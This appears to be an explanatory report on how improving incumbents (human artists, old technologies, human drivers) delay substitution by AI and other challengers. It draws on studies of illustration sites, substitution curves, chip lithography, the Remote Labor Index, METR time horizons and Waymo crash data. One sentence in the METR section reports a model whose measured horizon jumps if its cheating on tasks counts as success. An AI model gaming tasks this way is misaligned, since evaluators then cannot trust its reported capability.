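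To measure competition more directly, Kim and colleagues compared the series that artists drew, such as Pokémon or the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each series, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. If fans had posted 100 illustrations a month and AI users then added 50, the ratio would be 0.5. The estimates imply that a series with this ratio lost a further 45 percent of its bookmarks per post and 7 percent of its uploads, compared with a series without AI images. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the link with uploads is weaker and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.075).

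### Different tags and more series

Kim and colleagues looked at the kind of work each illustrator had posted before the launch, and ranked the illustrators by how common AI images had since become in that kind of work. They compared the top 15 percent, the most exposed, with the rest and found that the most exposed illustrators responded in two ways.

Illustrators responded partly by avoiding tags that AI users favoured. Tags are labels such as "black hair" that help viewers find a picture. Before the launch, about 20 percent of the most exposed illustrators' tags were among the 10 percent of tags where AI images later had the largest presence. After the launch, that share fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other illustrators.

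The most exposed illustrators also began to draw characters from a wider range of series. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging, because AI images are less likely to crowd out all of an artist's work if she draws both Pokémon and Naruto. But the change was small. The average number of series an illustrator posted about in a month rose by 0.06, or about one extra series every 17 months.

Both responses are forms of retreat, and neither requires better drawing. An illustrator can even drop a tag without changing the picture. Part of the change might have happened without AI, because the ranking selects illustrators who had used certain tags unusually often or concentrated on certain series, and such unusual habits tend to drift back towards the average. Researchers could estimate how much of the change comes from this drift by repeating the comparison with an invented launch date in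 early 2022.

The Pixiv study does not measure the quality of individual pictures, because the site restricts the collection of images. An abstract of another version, on Luohan Academy's page for *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, reports that creators with a notable "human touch" gained after the launch. The May 2026 paper does not include this result, so the abstract is weak evidence that distinctive work paid off.

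### Lower returns or withheld work

The fall in uploads has two main explanations. Illustrators may have drawn less because each picture now brought them fewer viewers and sales. Or they may have drawn as much as before but kept pictures off the site, in protest or to stop AI developers from training on them. Under the first explanation, uploads should have fallen on every site where AI images competed with illustrators' work, and under the second, mainly on sites whose AI policies illustrators objected to.

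Three other studies examined how artists responded to particular decisions about AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied Unsplash, a large site for free photographs. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studied the art site DeviantArt. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) studied two Chinese art sites, Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom. The percentages for the Chinese sites are based on estimates in the study's online appendix.

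| Site | Decision | Change in uploads | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | Released 25,000 images for AI training in summer 2020 | About 40% fewer by photographers in the dataset | Photographers outside the dataset |
| DeviantArt | Added an image generator in November 2022 and included members' art in its training data by default | 21% fewer by digital artists who did not use AI | Makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls |
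| Lofter | Opened an image generator in March 2023 and withdrew it two days later | 23% fewer in the first month, about 45% fewer in the next two | Artists who had joined earlier, at the same stage of membership |
| Graffiti Kingdom | Banned AI images in February 2023 | 19% more in the first month, 13% more in the second, no clear change in the third | Artists who had joined earlier, at the same stage of membership |

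The Unsplash case is the best evidence that artists withheld work because of AI training. Unsplash released its dataset two years before image generators became widely available, so photographers had little competition from AI at first. When the generators arrived, they competed with photographers inside and outside the dataset. Competition therefore does not easily explain why photographers in the dataset cut back more than those outside it.

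Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary by one of the researchers' universities, adds that photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training. They did not significantly change how much they posted on Instagram. Professionals and photographers with more images in the dataset reacted most strongly. The decline became steeper after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became widely available. By then photographers could see what AI developers were using pictures for, but some may also have begun to worry about competition from AI trained on their own work. The researchers did not ask them why they reacted as they did.

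The timing of artists' complaints on DeviantArt again suggests that training data mattered. Other image generators had been available for months, but according to Lin, most of the site's artists did not express concern until DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, and they learned that their work was in the training data by default. Two days later DeviantArt announced it had reversed the default, but the complaints continued, and artists sued in January 2023.

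Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. Relative to craft makers, the digital artists in this group cut their uploads to DeviantArt by 24 percent and to Instagram by a statistically insignificant 6 percent. Lin concludes that the artists were making as much art as before but withholding some of it from DeviantArt. But the margin of error for Instagram runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 8 percent, so production may have fallen somewhat too.

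Views and downloads per work on DeviantArt did not fall significantly for digital artists relative to craft makers, so lost attention is a less likely explanation there than on Pixiv. But Lin's sample consists of artists whose work DeviantArt had featured, and less established artists may have found it harder to keep their viewers.

Lofter's generator was available for only two days, and Lofter said it had not trained the tool on members' work, but uploads were still lower six months later. Pictures from such a short-lived tool could hardly have taken many viewers away from artists. Huang and colleagues argue that artists reacted to what they inferred from the launch about Lofter's attitude to AI and the future of human work on the site. On this account, some may have been protesting, while others expected more competition and saw less reason to build a following there.

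Huang and colleagues compared artists with others who had reached the same stage of membership earlier, so a general change in artists' mood in spring 2023 could have affected the result. But Graffiti Kingdom introduced its ban less than two weeks before Lofter opened its tool, and uploads there rose afterward, which makes a general slump unlikely. Some artists may have moved their work from one site to the other. On Lofter, popular artists and those who also posted elsewhere cut back more than others. An artist with a following on another site loses little by withholding work from Lofter.

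Huang and colleagues also used a language model to sort Lofter posts by the reasons artists gave for disliking AI art. Their three main concerns were that AI would replace artists, that its pictures were poor and that it infringed copyright. These statements support both explanations, because artists who fear replacement have reason to expect lower returns and those angry about copyright have reason to withhold work.

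The evidence for withholding is strongest on Unsplash and DeviantArt, where artists cut back but showed no clear change on Instagram. The evidence from Pixiv fits lower returns better than withholding. Illustrators there lost bookmarks, with the largest losses in the series that AI users copied most. Fear of AI training also does not easily explain why they cut back more than comic artists, since developers can train on comics too. But Kim and colleagues did not observe what illustrators posted on other sites, so some of the missing pictures may have appeared elsewhere.

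### Artists who adopted AI

About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's DeviantArt sample used AI, compared with fewer than 0.5 percent of established artists on Pixiv. Part of this gap arises because Lin counted anyone with at least one work labelled as AI art, while Kim and colleagues counted only those who used AI for most of their posts.

Lin estimates that established artists who adopted AI published 55 to 60 percent more works after DreamUp's launch, though the lower estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 130 percent. Newcomers who used AI and joined DeviantArt in August 2023 were far more productive, publishing about 1,500 works a month on average during their first three months. Their works seem to have received fewer downloads each than works by earlier members.

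More uploads by AI users do not show that human illustration improved. An artist might draw a character and have AI fill in the background, which adds AI to the existing method, or might replace that method by posting an image generated from a prompt. Lin's totals combine both kinds of picture with any the artists still drew entirely by hand.

### Less effort, or more effort per picture

Like any producer in a shrinking market, illustrators who expect fewer viewers have less reason to improve. If they spend less time drawing as a result, the effect is the opposite of a sailing ship effect. Suppose their skill would have improved by 2 percent a year without AI, but improves by only 1 percent because they practise less. AI then overtakes them sooner than a forecaster would expect from the earlier trend.

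Withholding work does not have this effect on the artist's own skill, because someone who draws as much as before gets as much practice. It may still slow other people's progress, since, as Lin points out, artists learn from one another's pictures. AI developers also lose new training material, which could slow the improvement of image generators and delay substitution even if human work did not improve. The loss of material on Unsplash was modest, however. Esade reports that over three years the release of the dataset reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent.

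Fewer uploads could mean better pictures. Suppose an illustrator used to draw ten pictures a month at four hours each, but now draws eight at five hours each. Her uploads have fallen by 20 percent, but she still works 40 hours and may be producing better art. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper by Joshua Gans, gives a reason to expect this. People have more incentive to put effort into their contributions when AI can generate similar ones.

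None of the four studies of artists measured the time spent on each picture. Lin's comparison of quality comes closest to testing whether the work changed. On Instagram, pictures that artists also posted on DeviantArt received about 9 percent more likes than those they posted only on Instagram, and this gap did not change significantly after DreamUp's launch. Artists therefore do not seem to have kept their best work off DeviantArt. But Lin compared pictures by the same artists, so the gap would stay the same if all their pictures had improved or worsened equally.

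Some drawing programs record how long an artist works on each file. Researchers could compare those records from before and after 2022 to check whether illustrators worked fewer hours in total or spent the same hours on fewer pictures. They would also need the files that artists never posted, because otherwise artists who withheld work would seem to be working less.

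## How an improving incumbent changes the date of substitution

When an incumbent method improves or declines, the date when a challenger overtakes it shifts by an amount that depends on how fast both are changing. The same improvement can delay that date by decades in one case and by a few months in another.

### The crossing date

Suppose a forecaster measures both methods by performance per unit of cost, such as usable pages of translation per dollar. The incumbent starts ahead by a factor D, so if D is 2, the challenger delivers half as much for the same money. The challenger then improves at a rate a and the incumbent at a rate h, both compounded continuously instead of once a year. This makes little difference at low rates, since a continuous 3 percent is 3.05 percent a year, but doubling every year is a continuous rate of only 69 percent (the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69).

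The logarithm of the incumbent's lead starts at ln(D) and shrinks by a − h every year, so the challenger catches up after

T = ln(D) / (a − h)

If the incumbent stood still, a challenger improving at rate a would close an initial gap of ratio D in ln(D)/a years. If the incumbent improves at a slower rate h, the wait is multiplied by a/(a − h). An incumbent that improves half as fast as the challenger doubles the wait, and one that improves nine tenths as fast makes it ten times as long. If the incumbent improves at least as fast as the challenger, the challenger never catches up.

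| Contest | Challenger's rate | Incumbent's starting lead | Incumbent's rate | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% a year | 2-fold | None | 23 |
| Slow | 3% a year | 2-fold | 1.5% a year | 46 |
| Fast | Doubles yearly | 16-fold | None | 4.0 |
| Fast | Doubles yearly | 16-fold | 5% a year | 4.3 |
| Fast | Doubles yearly | 16-fold | −5% a year | 3.7 |

An improvement of 1.5 percent a year delays the crossing by 23 years in the slow contest, while an improvement of 5 percent a year delays it by less than four months in the fast one. Sail and steam competed for decades, which was closer to the slow contest, but many measures of AI progress look more like the fast one.

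Only part of such a delay is a sailing ship effect, because h includes the improvement that would have happened without the threat. Suppose the incumbent in the slow contest would have improved by 1 percent a year anyway and the threat adds half a percentage point. The existing trend moves the crossing from 23 years to 35, and the threat moves it from 35 to 46. The extra half point causes about as much delay as the first full point because the gap between the two rates of improvement has already narrowed.

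For the same reason, a small error in the incumbent's rate changes the forecast a lot when the contest is close. If the true rate is 1.75 percent rather than 1.5, the crossing comes after 55 years, and if it is 1.25 percent, the crossing comes after 40. In the fast contest, the same error moves the date by about a week. A forecaster therefore needs a careful estimate of the incumbent's rate only when the challenger is slow.

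### Jumps, late responses and borrowing

Some incumbents improve once instead of steadily. A single gain that multiplies the incumbent's performance per unit of cost by some factor delays the crossing by J/(a − h), where J is the natural logarithm of that factor. For a gain of 30 percent, J is 0.26. If the incumbent is otherwise static, this gain delays the crossing by almost nine years in the slow contest and four and a half months in the fast one.

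Price cuts delay substitution in the same way. A translator who halves the fee doubles the pages per dollar, which gains 23 years against the slow challenger and one year against the fast one. The translator could halve the fee again a year later, but could do this only a few times.

Forecasters can also treat customers' habits as a fixed addition to the incumbent's lead. If customers switch only when the challenger is 20 percent better, the wait grows by about six years in the slow contest and three months in the fast one.

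The formula assumes that both rates last until the crossing, which is doubtful for a mature method. Suppose the incumbent in the slow contest improves by 1.5 percent a year for ten years and then reaches its physical limit. Its total gain is 15 percent in logarithms, which delays the crossing by 5 years, rather than the 23 years if the improvement had continued. A forecaster who treats a temporary improvement as permanent will therefore greatly overestimate the delay.

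A late start by the incumbent has a similar effect. If the incumbent begins to improve only in the tenth year of the slow contest, the crossing comes after 36 years instead of 46. In the fast contest, if the incumbent starts improving by 5 percent a year at the end of the third year, it delays the crossing by about one month.

Borrowing could matter more in a fast contest, because a faster challenger may also speed up the incumbent. If borrowing lets an incumbent continually improve at a quarter of the challenger's rate, the wait grows by a third whatever the challenger's speed, so the fast contest would last 5.3 years instead of 4.0. But this requires a continuing flow of useful knowledge. Stockfish made a large jump when it adopted a neural network and then returned to roughly its earlier pace of improvement, so the formula for a single gain fits it better.

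### From one date to a substitution curve

Users rarely all switch on the day that two methods become equally good. Some have a use for which the challenger works well early, and others have equipment or contracts that tie them to the old method. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a curve for the challenger's share over time and showed that it matched records of a wide variety of substitutions. With s as the challenger's share and t½ as the date when it reaches one half, the curve is:

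ln[s/(1 − s)] = k(t − t½)

The fraction s/(1 − s) gives the odds that a user has the new technology instead of the old one. A share of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and 90 percent means 9 to 1. The odds grow by the same proportion every year, so their logarithm follows a straight line with slope k. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end.

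The time a substitution takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, which Fisher and Pry called the takeover time, is about 4.4/k years. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) reproduces their list of 17 substitutions. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, 42 years for open-hearth steelmaking replacing the older Bessemer process, and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth. The largest departures from the curve were in rubber during the Second World War, when a major effort to promote synthetic rubber temporarily disturbed the trend.

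The curve describes a product's share of the market, not the amount produced. When demand is growing, producers can make more of an old product each year even as its share falls. Peterka gives the example of soap in Japan, where production rose between 1950 and 1957 although synthetic detergents were already replacing it. Rising sales are therefore not evidence that an incumbent is keeping its market share.

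To connect the curve with the crossing date, suppose that the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the logarithm of the performance ratio:

ln[s/(1 − s)] = β × ln(challenger's performance / incumbent's performance) = β(a − h)(t − T)

Performance again means performance per unit of cost, and β measures how strongly users react to a difference in it. A challenger twice as good as the incumbent has two thirds of the market if β is 1 and 94 percent if β is 4. Comparing this equation with Fisher and Pry's shows that the midpoint t½ is the crossing date T and that the slope k equals β(a − h).

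An incumbent that keeps improving therefore delays the midpoint and flattens the curve, while a single gain only delays the midpoint. With β at 4, the takeover time in the slow contest is 37 years if the incumbent does not improve and 73 years if it improves by 1.5 percent a year.

The same curve can arise even if every user picks the better method. Users have different needs, so the incumbent's starting lead may be 2-fold for one and 16-fold for another. If the challenger's performance doubles every year and the incumbent's stays the same, the first user switches after one year and the second after four. If the logarithms of these leads follow a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic, the result is exactly Fisher and Pry's curve, and β is larger when users are more alike. An incumbent confined to the users for whom its lead is largest can remain in use long after the average crossing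 date.

### Counting the response twice

Because the slope depends on a − h, a curve fitted to past shares already reflects any improvement the incumbent made in those years. Fisher and Pry recognised that the slope measures a difference, writing that the speed of substitution is not simply the pace of technical advance but "a measure of the unbalance in these factors between the competitive elements" (quoted in Coccia, 2019, *Killer Technologies*).

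Suppose a challenger improves at a rate of 0.40 a year, the incumbent improves at 0.10 in response, and β is 1. The log odds of the challenger's market share then rise by 0.30 a year. A forecaster who fits a curve when the challenger has 10 percent of the market will correctly expect it to reach half in 7.3 years. If the forecaster then reads about the sailing ship effect and subtracts another 0.10 for the incumbent's response, the forecast becomes 11 years, which is 3.7 years too long because the fitted curve already includes that response.

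A forecast that projects only the challenger's performance against a fixed human baseline does need the incumbent's improvement added.

A forecast from a fitted curve still needs adjusting if the incumbent's rate of improvement changes after the data end. In the same example, suppose the incumbent had not responded while the challenger grew to 10 percent. The fitted slope would be 0.40 and the forecast 5.5 years. If producers then responded by improving the incumbent at 0.10 a year, the actual wait would be 7.3 years. Measurements of the incumbent's performance would show whether its rate had changed. A recent bend in the line of log-odds would be a weaker sign, since a shortage of the new product would also bend it.

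Fitted curves have a mixed record. Cesare Marchetti, who applied the method to energy, used data from before 1940 to forecast oil's share of American energy consumption up to 1970. According to Peterka, the forecast was accurate to better than 1 percent, without a separate allowance for improvements in coal. But Fisher and Pry also listed 1981 as the halfway point for plastics replacing metal in cars, and cars are still mostly metal. A list of substitutions that are complete or well under way leaves out technologies that stalled with a small share, so it makes the curve look more dependable than it is.

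Peterka derived the slope in another way, from what producers can afford to build. In this model each technology pays for its own growth out of profits, with no lasting support from outside. If both products sell at the same price and need the same capital to expand, the price cancels out:

k = (old technology's cost per unit − new technology's cost per unit) / capital needed to add one unit of yearly output

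Suppose the old product costs $100 to make, the new one costs $90, and capacity for one more unit a year costs $100. Then k is 0.10 and the takeover time is 44 years. If the old producers cut their cost to $95, k falls to 0.05 and the takeover time doubles to 88 years.

A single cost cut therefore slows the whole substitution in Peterka's model, whereas in the model based on users' choices it only shifts the date. Peterka's model suits steel mills and power stations, which owners build slowly and at great expense. It suits software less well, because selling another copy needs little new capital, and it does not apply where investors finance a challenger through years of losses. The warning about double counting applies to both models, because the incumbent's costs or performance help determine the slope in each.

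### When both sides invest

So far the two rates have been given in advance. In Filatrella and De Liso's model they result from how much research each of two firms chooses to do to maximise its profit. The outcome depends on three parameters: the technology's performance ceiling; the efficiency of research, γ, which is how much performance a unit of money buys when the technology is far from that ceiling; and the interest rate, r, that the firm pays on money it borrows for research.

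In the simulations each firm's share of the market is its share of the two firms' total performance, so β is 1. Maximising profit then implies that once further research no longer pays for either firm,

new performance / old performance = [γ × m / (1 + r)] for the new firm ÷ [γ × m / (1 + r)] for the old firm

where m is the multiplier that falls from 0.37 towards zero as a technology approaches its ceiling. The technology that leads in the end is the one whose last unit of research money, after interest, buys more performance.

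In one simulation, the new technology's ceiling is five times as high as the old one's, while both firms have a γ of 2.55 and pay 5 percent interest. The firms stop research when the new technology's performance reaches 0.212 and the old one's reaches 0.179. The new technology then leads by only 18 percent and has about 54 percent of the market. The difference in ceilings has little effect because both firms find further research not worth its cost long before they reach their ceilings.

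Filatrella and De Liso then varied the parameters to find out when the old technology keeps the lead. It does if the new firm's γ is below about 2, compared with 2.55 for the old firm. It also does if the new firm pays more than 25 percent interest while the old firm pays 5 percent, or more than 30 percent while the old firm pays 10 percent. An incumbent can therefore stay ahead of a technology with five times its potential if the challenger's research is inefficient or lenders consider it too risky.

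A more capable new technology does not always lead the incumbent to improve more. As the new firm's γ rises to about 2, the old technology ends at a higher level. But when the new technology's ceiling is more than four times the old one's, the old technology ends at a lower level than it would against a less capable competitor.

The model's formula for market share explains why. The value to a firm of a little more performance is proportional to

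rival's performance / (own performance + rival's performance)²

With the firm's own performance set at 1, its incentive to improve is greatest against an equal rival, at 0.25. It falls to 0.16 against a rival that is either a quarter as good or four times as good. A weak rival takes few customers, and a small improvement would win few back from a very strong one. Similarly, British establishments responded most strongly to foreign entry in industries near the technological frontier.

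The incumbent's rate h is therefore likely to change during a contest. It may rise as the challenger approaches and fall after the crossing, once the challenger is well ahead. A forecaster who measures h while the two are close should not assume it will hold for decades.

The model omits several things that matter in real competition. It holds prices and market size constant, so the old firm cannot cut its price or benefit from growing demand. Neither firm can borrow ideas from the other. With β at 1, even a clearly worse product keeps a large share. Filatrella and De Liso note that customers may be more sensitive to quality than this, and that in the extreme case the better product takes the whole market. An 18 percent lead would then eliminate the old technology rather than leave the market almost evenly split.

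### Ten generations of chip lithography

In *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution*, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten generations of chip-printing machines introduced between 1972 and 2009 to see why some took over quickly and others slowly or never. Chipmakers knew about each new generation and wanted better machines, so ignorance or lack of interest does not explain the slow cases.

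Poor performance does not explain slow adoption either. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that every new generation of machine performed better than the one before, but that this was "a very small part of the explanation" for the speed of adoption. In one case, the new machine was three or four times better, but another element that users needed was not ready. He compared it to an excellent camera for which nobody sells good enough film.

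Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by two factors. The *emergence challenge* is the set of obstacles around the new technology, such as a missing component or a complementary product that still needs development. The *extension opportunity* is the room for improving the old technology, including its components and the products used with it. To assess both, they collected data on every machine in each generation and interviewed more than 30 industry experts. Tuck School of Business' *In with the New?* summarises the results:

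| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles around the new technology | Fast substitution | Intermediate |
| Many obstacles around the new technology | Intermediate | Slowest substitution |

According to the same summary, the combined effect of the two factors was large and highly significant. They therefore account for much more of the variation than the new machine's own performance does. But ten generations is a small sample for separating two factors and their combination from everything else that changed over 37 years. The experts may also have judged with hindsight, since someone who knows that a generation failed can more easily recall the obstacles it faced.

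In the crossing formula, the effects of a missing component and an improving incumbent multiply. Suppose a new machine starts at half the old one's useful performance and improves at a rate of 0.30 a year. If the old machine doesn't improve, the new one catches up in 2.3 years. If a missing component halves the new machine's useful performance again, ln(D) doubles and the wait becomes 4.6 years. If instead the old machine improves at 0.15 a year, the wait is also 4.6 years. With both the missing component and the improving incumbent, the wait is 9.2 years.

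Some generations may have failed because they took too long to overtake their predecessors, even though they would have done so eventually. A new generation arrived about every four years on average, so one that needed nine years to catch up could face two successors in that time, and customers might skip it altogether. A formula for two technologies cannot show that a delay can keep a technology from ever replacing its predecessor.

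Kapoor said that the industry's published roadmaps forecast that new generations would reach the mainstream in three to five years, but that more often than not they took twice as long, and many never took off. Ignoring an incumbent that improves half as fast as its challenger would produce this twofold error, but so would overestimating the challenger's rate of improvement by a factor of two, or overlooking a missing component. The doubling alone therefore doesn't show how much of the delay came from improvements to the old machines.

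The study measures how much room the old machines had to improve, so it also doesn't show that the threat caused them to improve. Better lenses or materials might have reached them even without competition from a new generation.

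## Whether AI forecasts allow for improving incumbents

Every forecast of when AI will take over some kind of work includes an assumption about the incumbent method, whether or not the forecaster states it. Most of the best-known measures of AI progress use a fixed human baseline, a record of what people achieved at some point in the past. Some forecasts allow the cost of human work to change, and others extend a trend in AI use.

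*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes growth models by Aghion and co-authors and by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that calculate how automation affects workers' share of income. In these models, human labour can become cheaper as AI spreads, but the share of jobs that AI can automate is an input rather than a result. A firm may keep its staff for longer if wages fall, but lower wages don't change when AI becomes able to do the work.

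A trend in actual use already includes any past response by the incumbent, as Fisher and Pry recognised. Forecasts based on such trends are harder to find for AI, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that few studies of AI and jobs look at adoption at all. One difficulty is that early data can hardly distinguish between growth rates that lead to forecasts years apart. For example, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by June. That is about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive roughly 3 trillion. If the odds of a mile being driverless doubled every year, driverless cars would account for half of all miles in about 14 years. If they doubled every 18 months, it would take 21 years.

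### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, and it uses a fixed baseline. It contains 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The projects include product design, architecture, video games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

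An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects in which at least two of the three decide the AI did at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent. Many agents delivered incomplete or unusable work, such as an 8-second video when the brief required 8 minutes.

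Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 17.9 percent for the previous version and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index compares every new AI system with the same files from professionals, who completed most of the projects with known dates within the five years before the index appeared. If designers have since become better or faster, the automation rate does not reflect it.

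Mazeika and colleagues' scoring system can be used to estimate how much professionals would have had to improve to hold AI's pass rate at 2.5 percent. The odds that AI's work would pass rose from 1:39 to about 1:1.4, a 27-fold increase in 13 months. The index also rates AI agents on an Elo scale, like the one for chess players, with the human baseline fixed at 1,000 points. That increase equals about 575 points on the scale. For professionals to offset it, evaluators would have had to prefer their new work to their work of 13 months earlier by 27 to 1. No improvement in the records of freelancers, illustrators or Go players comes close to that.

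The index has a measure of cost as well, which Mazeika and colleagues call *autoflation*:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of all projects using the cheaper of human and AI / cost using humans only)

Suppose there are two $500 projects, and AI can complete one of them for $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, so autoflation is 20 percent. If freelancers then halved their fees to $250, AI would no longer save clients anything, but autoflation would still be 20 percent because it is calculated from the original fees. Using current fees instead would make it reflect changes in the cost of human work.

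### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

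METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

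chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and k measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, a 50 percent horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, which implies a k of about 0.8. The margin of error for the 50 percent horizon was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

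Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The new tasks are much longer than the old ones, and most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

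Even measured times depend on who does the task. METR's contractors are new to the code they work on, so METR compares them to new hires and says its times are probably too long for experts who know a project well. If such an expert needs only a third of the contractor's time, the horizon measured against that expert is also a third as long. At the current rate, AI would make up that difference in less than six months. Leaving out failed attempts can instead make the measured times too short, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer than those who succeeded.

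### How much faster people would have to work

If people learned to do every task in half the time, METR's human completion times would halve, and so would AI's time horizon. At the current pace of AI progress, the horizon would return to its previous length in 3.6 months. People would have to become about ten times as fast every year to hold it steady.

Output per hour in American business has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the Second World War. Workers who use AI have made larger gains, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials. The table converts some of these gains into the amount of AI progress they would offset, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months:

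| Gain in human speed | AI progress it offsets |
|---|---|
| 2% (about one year of growth in output per hour) | 3 days |
| 15% | 3 weeks |
| 30% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 2½ months |
| 100% | 3.6 months |

This comparison is limited because a programmer who gets faster reduces the time a person needs for a task, but doesn't change whether AI can do it. Speed helps the programmer compete mainly by lowering the cost of each job. METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so the programmer would gain little from speed alone.

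Forecasters have made much larger errors about AI than they could make by ignoring human progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50 percent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a 2 percent gain in human speed would have changed the forecast by half an hour. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). How METR treats cheating can change the measured horizon even more. Metavert reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

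Forecasts also err in the other direction by overstating how well AI performs on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work were 16 and 9 minutes.

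A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach METR's present level in about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied, so reaching that level could take considerably longer. The delay would come from AI's weaknesses and from work that is messier than METR's tasks, and it would not require people to have improved. A forecaster who corrects for this delay should not also count it as a response by the incumbent, and the same applies to weak baselines in fluid dynamics.

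### Human drivers as a moving baseline

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure comes from police crash reports and estimates of how many miles people drive in the cities where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's taxis use, and excludes freeways.

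Waymo adjusts this figure in two ways, one of which allows for where its taxis drive. Suppose a city centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. Drivers who split their miles equally between the two would have a rate of 4. If three quarters of Waymo's miles are in the centre, its taxis should be compared with a rate of 5.

The other adjustment adds crashes that nobody reports to the police, which American regulators estimate at 32 percent of all injury crashes. This raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag opens, and its cars also had 82 percent fewer of those. The size of the advantage therefore doesn't depend much on the estimate of unreported crashes. It varies by city, from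 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, where the human rate is much higher.

It is less clear whether the benchmark keeps up with changes in human driving. In a June 2026 post, Waymo describes a comparison with human drivers "over the same period", but according to its methodology page, the benchmark data come from two papers from 2024 and 2025. If Waymo does not update the underlying crash records, the benchmark will miss any recent improvement in human driving.

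Human-driven cars have been getting safer for reasons mostly unrelated to robotaxis. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Twenty carmakers agreed in 2016 to make it standard in the United States, before any company sold rides without a human driver. It is therefore part of the counterfactual trend, meaning the improvement that would have happened without robotaxis, even though it uses some of the same sensors as a driverless car.

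Insurance claims give a rough idea of how much safer modern cars make human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. These figures imply that the newest cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average car, though some of that difference may come from who buys new cars.

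Emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, where Waymo's advantage is among the smallest. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 169 rear-end crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 88. If better braking halved the human number, it would be about the same as Waymo's. But Waymo's advantage in injury crashes of all kinds would only fall from 82 to 81 percent, because rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human total. Waymo's number would fall too, since it includes crashes regardless of fault, and in some of the 88 a human driver presumably ran into a Waymo car.

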